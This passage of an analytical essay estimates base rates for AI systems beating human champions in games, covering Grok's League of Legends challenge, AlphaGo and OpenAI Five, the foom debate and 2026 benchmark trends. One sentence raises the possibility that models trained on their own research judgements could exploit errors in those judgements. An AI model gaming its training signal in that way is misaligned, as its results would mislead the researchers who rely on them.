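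T1, the reigning world champions, accepted at once. Sheep Esports (2025) reported that the co-founder of Riot Games, which publishes League of Legends, replied "Let's Discuss". T1's best-known player, Lee Sang-hyeok (Faker), said in December that he believed the team could win. xAI seems to have taken the project seriously. PC Gamer's *A Grok update was apparently delayed* cites a Business Insider investigation in which three unnamed sources described at least five "war rooms" at xAI late that year, one devoted to teaching Grok the game.

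But Grok 5 ran late. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) said it was expected in the first quarter of 2026. By April the match still had no confirmed date, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*. That article also mentions rumours, which xAI had not confirmed, that unusually successful accounts on the Korean server belonged to an AI.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Musk predicted Grok 5 would surpass a rival model within "2 or 3 months". Even Grok 4.8, an earlier model in the series, was still in training. Two months from then is 10 January 2027, so on Musk's schedule Grok 5 would probably arrive too late for a match in 2026. Apparently no one had announced that the match was off, and no public game had been played.

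The challenge had by then been open for 350 days, longer than any training window in the table except perhaps that of Polaris. Grok's training window is unknown, because xAI has published no dated League of Legends result for it. Musk's challenge succeeds only if the match takes place by the deadline and Grok wins, so the share of contests won doesn't by itself give the chance of success. If the match has a 10% chance of taking place by the deadline, and Grok has a 67% chance of winning if it does, the challenge has about a 7% chance of succeeding.

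### The share of contests won

The best starting point is the nine contests whose results became public at the time, because outsiders usually forecast matches whose results they will see. The systems won six of the nine, or 67%.

With nine cases, the usual margin of error is unreliable. It would give a range of 36% to 97%, and if the systems had won all nine, it would give a margin of zero. An interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927 works better for small samples:

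interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share won, n is the number of contests and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For six wins in nine, the part in square brackets is 0.880 ± 0.375, and dividing by 1.427 gives a range of 35% to 88%. The record could therefore come from systems that usually lose or from systems that win about seven times in eight.

A forecaster who needs one number can use Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the count. This gives 7 out of 11, or 64%.

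| Reference class | Won | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result public at the time, window up to a year | 6 of 9 | 67% | 35–88% |
| The same, self-play systems only | 5 of 7 | 71% | 36–92% |
| The same, window up to 20 months | 8 of 11 | 73% | 43–90% |
| The same, first contest of each system only | 4 of 6 | 67% | 30–90% |
| All contests, including those disclosed later | 11 of 15 | 73% | 48–89% |
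| All contests where the system started behind | 5 of 7 | 71% | 36–92% |

The self-play row excludes Polaris and DeepZenGo. DeepZenGo is a borderline case because its networks may have learned partly from its own games, and including it lowers the share to 5 of 8. The longer window adds Deep Blue's win and, if Libratus counts as a continuation of Claudico, Libratus's win.

The share varies only between 67% and 73% because the same few matches make up most of every row. The intervals are too narrow because they treat the contests as independent. Six of the fifteen contests were matches OpenAI Five played within nine months of its Benchmark win, and if one of those versions was strong enough to beat professionals, the next one probably was too.

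The last row comes closest to measuring how often a system improves enough. In the other contests, the system may already have been good enough when its window began. Master, for example, had won 60 games in a row against professionals before AlphaGo played Ke Jie. In seven cases, the latest results suggested that the system was weaker than its coming opponents:

- AlphaGo before Lee Sedol, OpenAI's one-against-one program, OpenAI Five before Team Lithium, Polaris and Sophy all went on to win, though Polaris won by only one session.
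- OpenAI Five at The International and DeepZenGo lost.

Longer windows may help, but the evidence is weak. Systems won seven of the eight contests with windows of at least 60 days, but only four of the seven with shorter ones. If window length made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the longer windows would occur about 23% of the time.

### Gains per month

The second base rate is how fast systems improve. If a forecaster can estimate how far behind a system is, this rate is more useful than the share of contests won, but fewer cases have ratings.

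| System | Interval | Elo gain | Gain per month | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1996 to 1997 | 14½ months | 180 | 12 | Two matches of six games |
| OpenAI Five, results against people | 7⅔ months | At least 450 | At least 59 | Only five games at the start |
| AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master | 10–14 months | 1,119 | 80–112 | Uncertain date of the later copy |
| AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee | 5 months | 595 | 119 | Different hardware |
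| OpenAI Five, against its older version | 7⅔ months | 1,200 | 157 | Older version had not trained on the new release |
| OpenAI's one-against-one program | 1 month | 580 | 580 | Conversion borrowed from another system |
| AlphaStar, December 2018 | 1 week | 478 | 2,080 | Games between agents only |

The self-play systems improved by 59 to 2,080 points a month. Including windows longer than 14 months adds Deep Blue and lowers the minimum to 12 points a month. The choice of reference class therefore affects this base rate far more than it affects the share of contests won.

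The monthly rates differ mostly because they were measured over different lengths of time. Every estimate over five months or more lies between 12 and 157 points a month, while the two estimates over shorter periods are several times higher. AlphaStar's rate comes from one week early in its training, when progress was fast. At that rate it would have gained more than 10,000 points in five months, which no system has come close to doing. Even if it gained only about 200 points against people that week, the monthly rate would be 870. A forecaster should therefore use rates measured over periods about as long as the one being forecast.

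### How the cases were selected

The share of matches won may reflect how cautious developers are more than how quickly their systems improve, because developers usually choose when to play. If a developer can measure its system's strength well and always waits until the system has a 70% chance of winning, it will win about 70% of its matches. Gaining 20 rating points a month instead of 200 would delay each match but wouldn't change that percentage.

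Tournament dates limit this choice. OpenAI wanted to play at The International, which takes place in August whether or not a system is ready. OpenAI's one-against-one program won there in 2017, and OpenAI Five lost there in 2018. Musk's challenge named only a year, so xAI was free to wait.

Developers can also choose the opponent and the rules. The first professional to play DeepMind's StarCraft agent did not play his usual race, and OpenAI restricted the choice of heroes against OG. Results were often worse when organisers chose harder conditions. At The International, a third party chose the heroes, and the January agent that lost to MaNa had to use the camera.

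Private tests create a different bias, because developers can choose which results to disclose. Systems won five of the six contests that developers disclosed later, compared with six of the nine that outsiders could follow at the time. Selective disclosure could easily produce a difference of that size. If systems won five of ten private matches, and developers published every win but only one loss, the public record would also show five wins in six.

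There is no direct evidence that any of these developers hid losses in this way. OpenAI published its loss to Team Secret, and Sony's paper describes Sophy's defeat in July as well as its win in October. But OpenAI published its full list of matches after beating OG, and a project that never beat anyone would have had less reason to publish one.

DeepMind and OpenAI account for 12 of the 15 contests, and for seven of the nine whose results were public at the time. They had far more computing power and larger teams than most developers of game programs. The base rates therefore apply better to well-funded projects at these two laboratories than to AI systems in general. The other developers won one of their two public contests, but two contests are too few to show whether they do worse.

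The table of monthly gains also includes only systems that went on to beat leading professionals. DeepZenGo, which didn't win either of its matches, has no comparable series of ratings, and neither does any abandoned project. Typical gains are probably lower than those in the table, though nobody can say by how much without records from failed projects.

### A forecast as of 27 January 2016

The base rates can also give a forecast for AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol as of the day the public learned of it, as long as the calculation excludes AlphaGo's own later gains.

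AlphaGo's October rating was 3,140, about 372 Elo points below Lee's estimated rating. A ratings site gave Fan a 3% chance of winning a game against Lee, which corresponds to a difference of 604 points. DeepMind's paper rated Fan at 2,908, so Lee's rating on the same scale was about 3,512.

The match began 152 days after Fan's last game, or five months. AlphaGo therefore needed to gain about 74 points a month to draw level. The rates from the other systems with windows of several months give these results:

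| Assumed gain per month | Basis | Gain by March | AlphaGo's lead over Lee | Chance in one game | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No improvement | 0 | −372 | 11% | 1% |
| 12 | Deep Blue | 60 | −312 | 14% | 2% |
| 59 | OpenAI Five, against people | 295 | −77 | 39% | 30% |
| 157 | OpenAI Five, against its older version | 785 | +413 | 92% | 99% |

To get one forecast from this table, a forecaster has to decide how likely each rate is. If every rate from 12 to 157 is equally likely, AlphaGo's average chance of winning the match is 57%. Leaving out Deep Blue, which did not learn by self-play, narrows the range to 59–157 and raises the chance to 78%.

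These figures leave out the uncertainty in the gap. AlphaGo had played only ten games against Fan, so its rating had a standard error of about 140 points. Including this error lowers the two forecasts only slightly, to about 56% and 75%, because the error could go in either direction and the range of possible gains was already wide.

Excluding AlphaGo's two matches, systems won four of the seven contests whose results were public at the time. That share, 57%, is close to the first forecast, but the agreement is a coincidence, since both numbers could easily have been 20 points higher or lower.

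Nobody could have made exactly this forecast in January 2016, because OpenAI Five did not exist yet. Of the systems with a measured monthly gain, only Deep Blue had already played. A forecaster using only Deep Blue's rate would have given AlphaGo a 2% chance, or about 6% after allowing for uncertainty in AlphaGo's October rating. To justify a higher chance, the forecaster would have needed a reason to think that AlphaGo could improve much faster than Deep Blue had.

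DeepMind's paper gave a good reason to expect a gain of more than 12 points a month, because a full training pass for AlphaGo took only about a month, while IBM had needed more than a year for its new chips. But this could not show whether the gain would be 50 points or 150.

DeepMind could have settled much of that question in January by publishing the current version's win rate against the October version. A 90% win rate, for example, would have meant a gain of 382 Elo points in three and a half months. If the whole gain carried over to games against people, AlphaGo would already have been about level with Lee, with six weeks left to improve.

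## What fast gains in games imply for forecasts of general AI capability

AlphaGo beat a European champion five months before it beat Lee Sedol. Some writers take this as a general warning, arguing that the difference between an ordinary person and an expert is small compared with the whole range of possible ability, so a system that improves quickly will pass through the human level without stopping. Once a developer has a method that works, its system could go from plainly worse than people to plainly better in weeks. Evidence a few months old would then be a poor guide to what the system can do.

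### Yudkowsky on AlphaGo Zero

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about "foom", a sudden rise in which one AI system outgrows the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts from different companies, so no single laboratory could pull far ahead. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that DeepMind's new program, AlphaGo Zero, was evidence against Hanson's view.

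AlphaGo Zero used none of what people had learned about Go over centuries, had a simpler design than its predecessors, and was stronger than all of them. Within about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky's older argument for very fast gains relied on AI systems that improve their own design. AlphaGo Zero didn't do that, so he concluded that such gains don't require it. He also says he bet against AlphaGo improving so fast and lost money.

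He grants that AlphaGo is not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which self-play works. But people had the same rules and still needed centuries to learn the game. He argues that anyone who expects slower progress elsewhere must assume that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast learner can't pick up quickly. He wants them to state that assumption openly and watch for evidence against it.

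The essay mixes two time spans, three days and two years. AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, but only after years of work on the method, so two years is the better guide to how fast the ability arrived. DeepMind's lead was also shorter than the essay might suggest, since Facebook had rebuilt the system by 2019.

### Hanson and Christiano reply

Hanson answered that the dispute was about whether one system could outgrow everyone else at tasks as varied as those in the world economy, a much broader question than skill at a board game. Computer science already had many simple tools that do one kind of job far better than people, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he counted AlphaGo Zero as another. Most software solves problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. He therefore doubted that any single discovery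 would be enough for general AI, and saw one more tool as little evidence either way. He thought progress averaged over all fields had been so slow that human-level AI might take centuries.

That estimate now looks much too long. General-purpose models write software, prove theorems and play unfamiliar games, all using broadly the same kind of network. This suggests that general AI needs fewer separate tools than Hanson expected, although developers still build a lot of ordinary software around the models.

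Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, debated the same question with Yudkowsky in 2021. He accepted that DeepMind had moved well ahead of the trend in Go and tried to estimate how far. Programs had been improving by about 200 Elo points a year, and DeepMind's best program of 2017 was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. Faster hardware during play explained at least two of those years, and self-play had inflated the ratings. Christiano's final guess was that DeepMind was about ten years ahead.

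He attributes the jump to how little anyone had invested in computer Go before. As a technology becomes valuable, more teams look for improvements, which leaves fewer easy ones for a newcomer to find. He therefore expects very useful AI to change the economy before overwhelmingly powerful AI does. As a test, he proposed that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He conceded that if AI became good at improving AI in the way AlphaZero became good at Go, the change would happen extremely fast.

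Yudkowsky replied that steady technical progress need not have steady effects. For example, a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average, but grows if the average is 1.001. He also suspected that someone had chosen handicap stones as the measure in hindsight, to make progress in Go look smooth. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014 and that he was using a stone to mean a fixed number of Elo points.

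Christiano has the better explanation of Go, because DeepMind used far more computing power on the game than earlier developers had. AI progress could still be fast if his argument is right, since heavy investment may make the trend much steeper as well as remove the jumps. Someone forecasting over a few months may not be able to tell a steep trend from a jump.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

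AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, has measured how long programs took to go from beginner to top level in several games.

| Game | Beginner level | Top human level | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | By 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 years |

The dates involve some judgement. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a program rated about 800, a figure from a chart whose sources the group could not find. It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2,902 and the best human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2,851. Rybka's rating comes from games between programs, so the comparison is rough. Ending with Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 would shorten the period to 40 years.

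*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie in May 2017 to date when AI passed the best human players. Three games can't show that AlphaGo was the stronger player, so Grace adds a second argument. A version from October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version would have won at least 11% of its games against Ke, the October version should have won at least half of its games against him. This assumes that strength carries over from one opponent to another, which it doesn't always do, but the margin is large enough that the date is probably right.

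The StarCraft figure is the weakest. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives 21 years as the time from beginner to "high professional" level. Korzekwa labels that end point "superhuman" in his table, but in the text he claims only that AlphaStar played at a broadly high professional level. In October 2019, playing on the public ladder under stricter limits, AlphaStar still ranked below the very best players, so AI had not fully crossed the human range after 21 years.

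These decades are consistent with the fast gains of AlphaGo and OpenAI Five, because they measure how long a whole field took, including the years in which nobody had a good method. A single system with a good method can cover the last part of the range quickly. In chess, professional level begins at a rating of about 2,200, and the highest human rating on record in 2020 was 2,882. Programs would need 16 years to cover that distance at their average pace since 1957, about 43 points a year, but less than six months at AlphaGo's pace of 119 points a month. An Elo point doesn't represent the same amount of learning in chess as in Go, but the difference in pace is far too large for that to matter.

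A system passes through the range of human skill quickly only if it is already improving fast. In chess, that range spans about 2,080 rating points from beginner to the human record. This is about three times the gap between the human record and the best program, which was about 676 points higher by July 2020, with a rating of 3,558.

Chess, which many developers worked on for decades, also supports Christiano's point about investment. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating of the best program in each year from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump worth ten or more years of earlier progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years, and it was partly an artefact because the association moved some programs to faster computers at about the same time as a strong new version of Rybka arrived.

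### Jumps in other technologies

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looks for such jumps in 37 technological trends. She measures each jump by how many years the old trend would have needed to produce the same improvement. Ten events were clearly worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project's main page, counts another 53 that were smaller or less certain.

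The Atlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner of 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But no plane had the range until 1919, and by then planes could cross about four times as fast as the liners. The record jumped because the speed of planes didn't count until they had the range to cross. Grace thinks people could have predicted some jumps like this by watching both trends.

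Public matches can make steady private progress look sudden, because a program usually plays few games against leading players until its developers think it is ready.

Some jumps were also the start of a faster trend. In 1986 researchers found a new family of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. The highest temperature at which any known material did this rose from about 30 kelvin to over 90 the next year, and to around 125 by 1988. After a jump, then, the old rate of progress may no longer be a good basis for forecasts.

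These counts are hard to use as a base rate because AI Impacts mostly examined cases that somebody had suggested as possible jumps. The essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* starts from 50 technologies instead and finds "big" jumps in 12. Its guess is that a third of those would survive closer study, which would leave 4 in 50, and that even this is probably too high.

Much smaller jumps than these can also ruin a forecast over a few months. AlphaGo's gain of 595 points before the Lee match equalled about three years of progress at Christiano's trend of 200 points a year. AI Impacts wouldn't count that as even a moderate jump, since its threshold is ten years, but the gain turned AlphaGo from a clear underdog into the probable winner.

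AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person, is especially likely to arrive with a jump in progress. AI Impacts finds none of the arguments for this convincing, but treats the question as open. One argument is that a system that has to match people at every part of a job before it can replace them will by then be far better than people at some parts. AI Impacts replies that new technology rarely has to replace people all at once, because people and the technology can share the work for a while.

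In a match, the program has to play the whole game without human help. MaNa beat AlphaStar by exploiting one weakness, despite AlphaStar's advantage in speed. In most jobs, a person can step in when the AI runs into trouble, so AI can become useful earlier and more gradually there than in a match.

### What makes games favourable

Games have exact rules, so a computer can simulate them with little computation. The result gives a clear score, and self-play provides unlimited practice against an opponent of the right strength. AlphaGo Zero's training used all three. Even in some games, self-play alone was not enough. AlphaStar needed human games to start from, and Gran Turismo Sophy raced badly against people if it had practised only against itself.

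Other kinds of work share these features to different degrees:

| Feature | Coding | Mathematics | Open-ended research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | For the programming language, but not for what users want | Yes, in a formal proof | Few |
| Cheap simulation | Usually | Software can check formal proofs | For some computer experiments, but not for most laboratory work |
| Clear score | Only as good as the tests | For whether a proof is correct, but not for whether the theorem is interesting | Rarely |
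| Unlimited practice | Many tasks, but fewer reliable tests | Many problems, but no opponent that improves in step | Little |

In coding, a model can write a program, run it against tests and learn from the result. But the tests may be wrong, whereas the rules of Go never score a win as a loss. In February 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software problems. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the share in the full set is probably lower.

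Mathematics is closer to Go, because software can check every step of a formal proof. Progress there has also been very fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% about fourteen months later. Epoch corrected the set during that time and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

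Research lacks most of the features that make fast gains possible in games. Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, but they fit the pattern, because agents get quick feedback when they run an experiment but not when they judge whether its result means anything.

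Fast gains in games are therefore better evidence of fast progress to come in formal mathematics, and in coding tasks with good tests, than in research as a whole. This may change if models learn to judge research well enough to train on their own judgements, but they could also learn to exploit errors in those judgements.

### General-purpose models on games

AlphaGo and OpenAI Five each learned one game. Developers now also test general-purpose models on games that they did not train for specially.

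Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions, opened its Game Arena with DeepMind in August 2025 so that language models could play one another. The first event was a chess knockout among eight models, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. If the two had been equally strong and no game could end in a draw, o3 would have had about a 6% chance of winning all four games. A knockout also ranks the models on a single date, so it doesn't show how much any of them improved.

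ARC-AGI-3 gives a better view of change over time. It consists of small interactive games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published these scores during 2026:

| Date | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | *ARC-AGI-3*, as revised in April |
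| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | *Claude Opus 5* |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* |

The best score rose by about 30 percentage points in four months and by another 32 in the next 41 days. But the models come from two companies, and each had been in development for months before its score appeared, so the dates mark when outsiders learned of an ability the models had acquired earlier.

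On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a different one. A harness is the software that presents the game to the model and passes its actions back. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for managing context, the information a model has available as it works. The same model got both scores on the same day, so the 37-point difference doesn't represent progress since July. A fair comparison with Claude Opus 5 uses the 62.7% score.

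The difference does show how much the software around a model, called a harness, can affect its score. A developer who improves the harness may raise the score without further training, much as faster hardware can help a program that searches. Someone forecasting a score needs to know which harness the test will use.

### Broad measures over the same months

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score for each model. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis of the index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An undated Epoch page, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, reports a rise of about 15 points a year from April 2024, about 90% faster than before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

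At 14 to 16 points a year, the index would have risen by about six or seven points between March and September 2026, slightly less than the difference between OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and GPT-5. Over the same months, the best ARC-AGI-3 score went from almost nothing to 62.7%. The index therefore shows no sign of a sudden jump in general capability during that period, though this rate is itself fast.

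METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's report from January 2026, puts the horizon at 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. In March METR corrected its method, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in May, estimates that the horizon for 80% success doubles about every four months.

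METR can no longer measure the strongest models well. In May it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. METR's horizons therefore can't show whether progress sped up over the summer. They are also based on a 50% success rate, which is too low for many uses, so people can't necessarily trust a model with a 16-hour horizon to do two days of work.

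The evidence on actual research conflicts. Ramez Naam, in his September 2026 essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Anthropic reported the same month that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. But Anthropic had its own models make those ratings, and leading work under human supervision is different from completing a research task alone. Neither measure is good enough to settle how much these models' research ability improved.

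### Why one test can jump while an average moves steadily

A score between 0% and 100% usually follows an S-shaped curve. The Elo formula gives an example. Suppose a model's ability rises by 300 points every quarter, and its score on a test depends on the difference between its ability and the test's difficulty:

| Ability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|
| −900 | 0.6% |
| −600 | 3% |
| −300 | 15% |
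| 0 | 50% |
| +300 | 85% |
| +600 | 97% |

Ability rises at the same rate throughout, but the score hardly moves at first, then gains 35 percentage points in one quarter and 35 in the next. If there are ten such tests with difficulties 300 points apart, every test moves to the next row each quarter, and the average score rises by about 10 percentage points. At any time, scores are rising quickly on one or two tests and are near zero or near the maximum on the others.

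Success rates can also rise quickly when a task has many steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time will finish the task about 11% of the time. At 95% a step, it will finish about 60% of the time. Similarly, planes had to be able to cross the whole Atlantic before their speed could count towards the record for crossing it.

ARC-AGI-3 may be a case of this. A model that scores 0.50% is far from finishing most of the games, but the score doesn't show how much the model must improve before it can. People also tend to notice whichever test has the fastest-rising scores. It would be as wrong to expect scores for every ability to rise by 30 percentage points in six weeks as it would have been to conclude in March that models were making no progress on unfamiliar games.

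An average can also mislead, because it can rise smoothly while one dangerous or valuable ability goes from almost useless to reliable, and that change is often what a forecaster needs to predict. The average is the better guide to the overall pace, but a forecast of one ability also needs an estimate of the point at which that ability starts to improve quickly.

### Forecasting over a window of months

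A forecast should start from the date of the latest test and allow for progress since then, as with AlphaGo's October games. METR tested the early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its chart on 8 May, so the measurement was at least five weeks old when outsiders saw it. Developers may also have stronger systems that outsiders cannot test. On 6 October OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released.

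Suppose a model had a time horizon of 10 hours when someone tested it, and the question is whether the best model will reach 40 hours, about a working week. The three published doubling times give these horizons:

| Doubling time | After 5 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 33 hours | 67 hours | 172 hours |
| 4 months | 24 hours | 40 hours | 80 hours |
| 196 days | 17 hours | 24 hours | 36 hours |

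If the test is new and the deadline is five months away, none of the three rates reaches 40 hours, so the answer is "probably not". If the test was already three months old, the window is eight months and two of the three rates reach 40 hours, which changes the answer to "quite possibly".

The range also has to widen as the window gets longer. The fastest rate gives about twice the horizon of the slowest after five months, and nearly five times as much after a year. The table covers only uncertainty about the rate, so a full range would be wider, to allow for errors in the first measurement and for a change of method that speeds up progress. As with games, the rate should come from a period about as long as the window.

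The model has improved a great deal in every cell of the table, but in five of the nine it is still short of 40 hours. A forecaster can be almost certain that a system will get better and still be unsure whether it will be good enough. The 67% base rate for public contests is mostly evidence about the second question, but it can't replace an estimate of how far a particular system has to go.

Surveys of experts can show whether such forecasts tend to be too high or too low. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from specialists and from people with strong forecasting records. Its 2026 report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* compares experts' expectations with recent scores, which suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Before the game matches, some forecasters had expected too much of the systems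 and others too little.

The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, asked about a much higher threshold, AGI, defined as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050. Experts could underestimate next year's test scores and still be about right on this date, because the remaining work may lie in tasks that lack clear scores and are hard to practice. Someone predicting a test score six months ahead should probably guess higher than the median expert, but there are no results yet to show whether the experts' AGI date is too early or too late.
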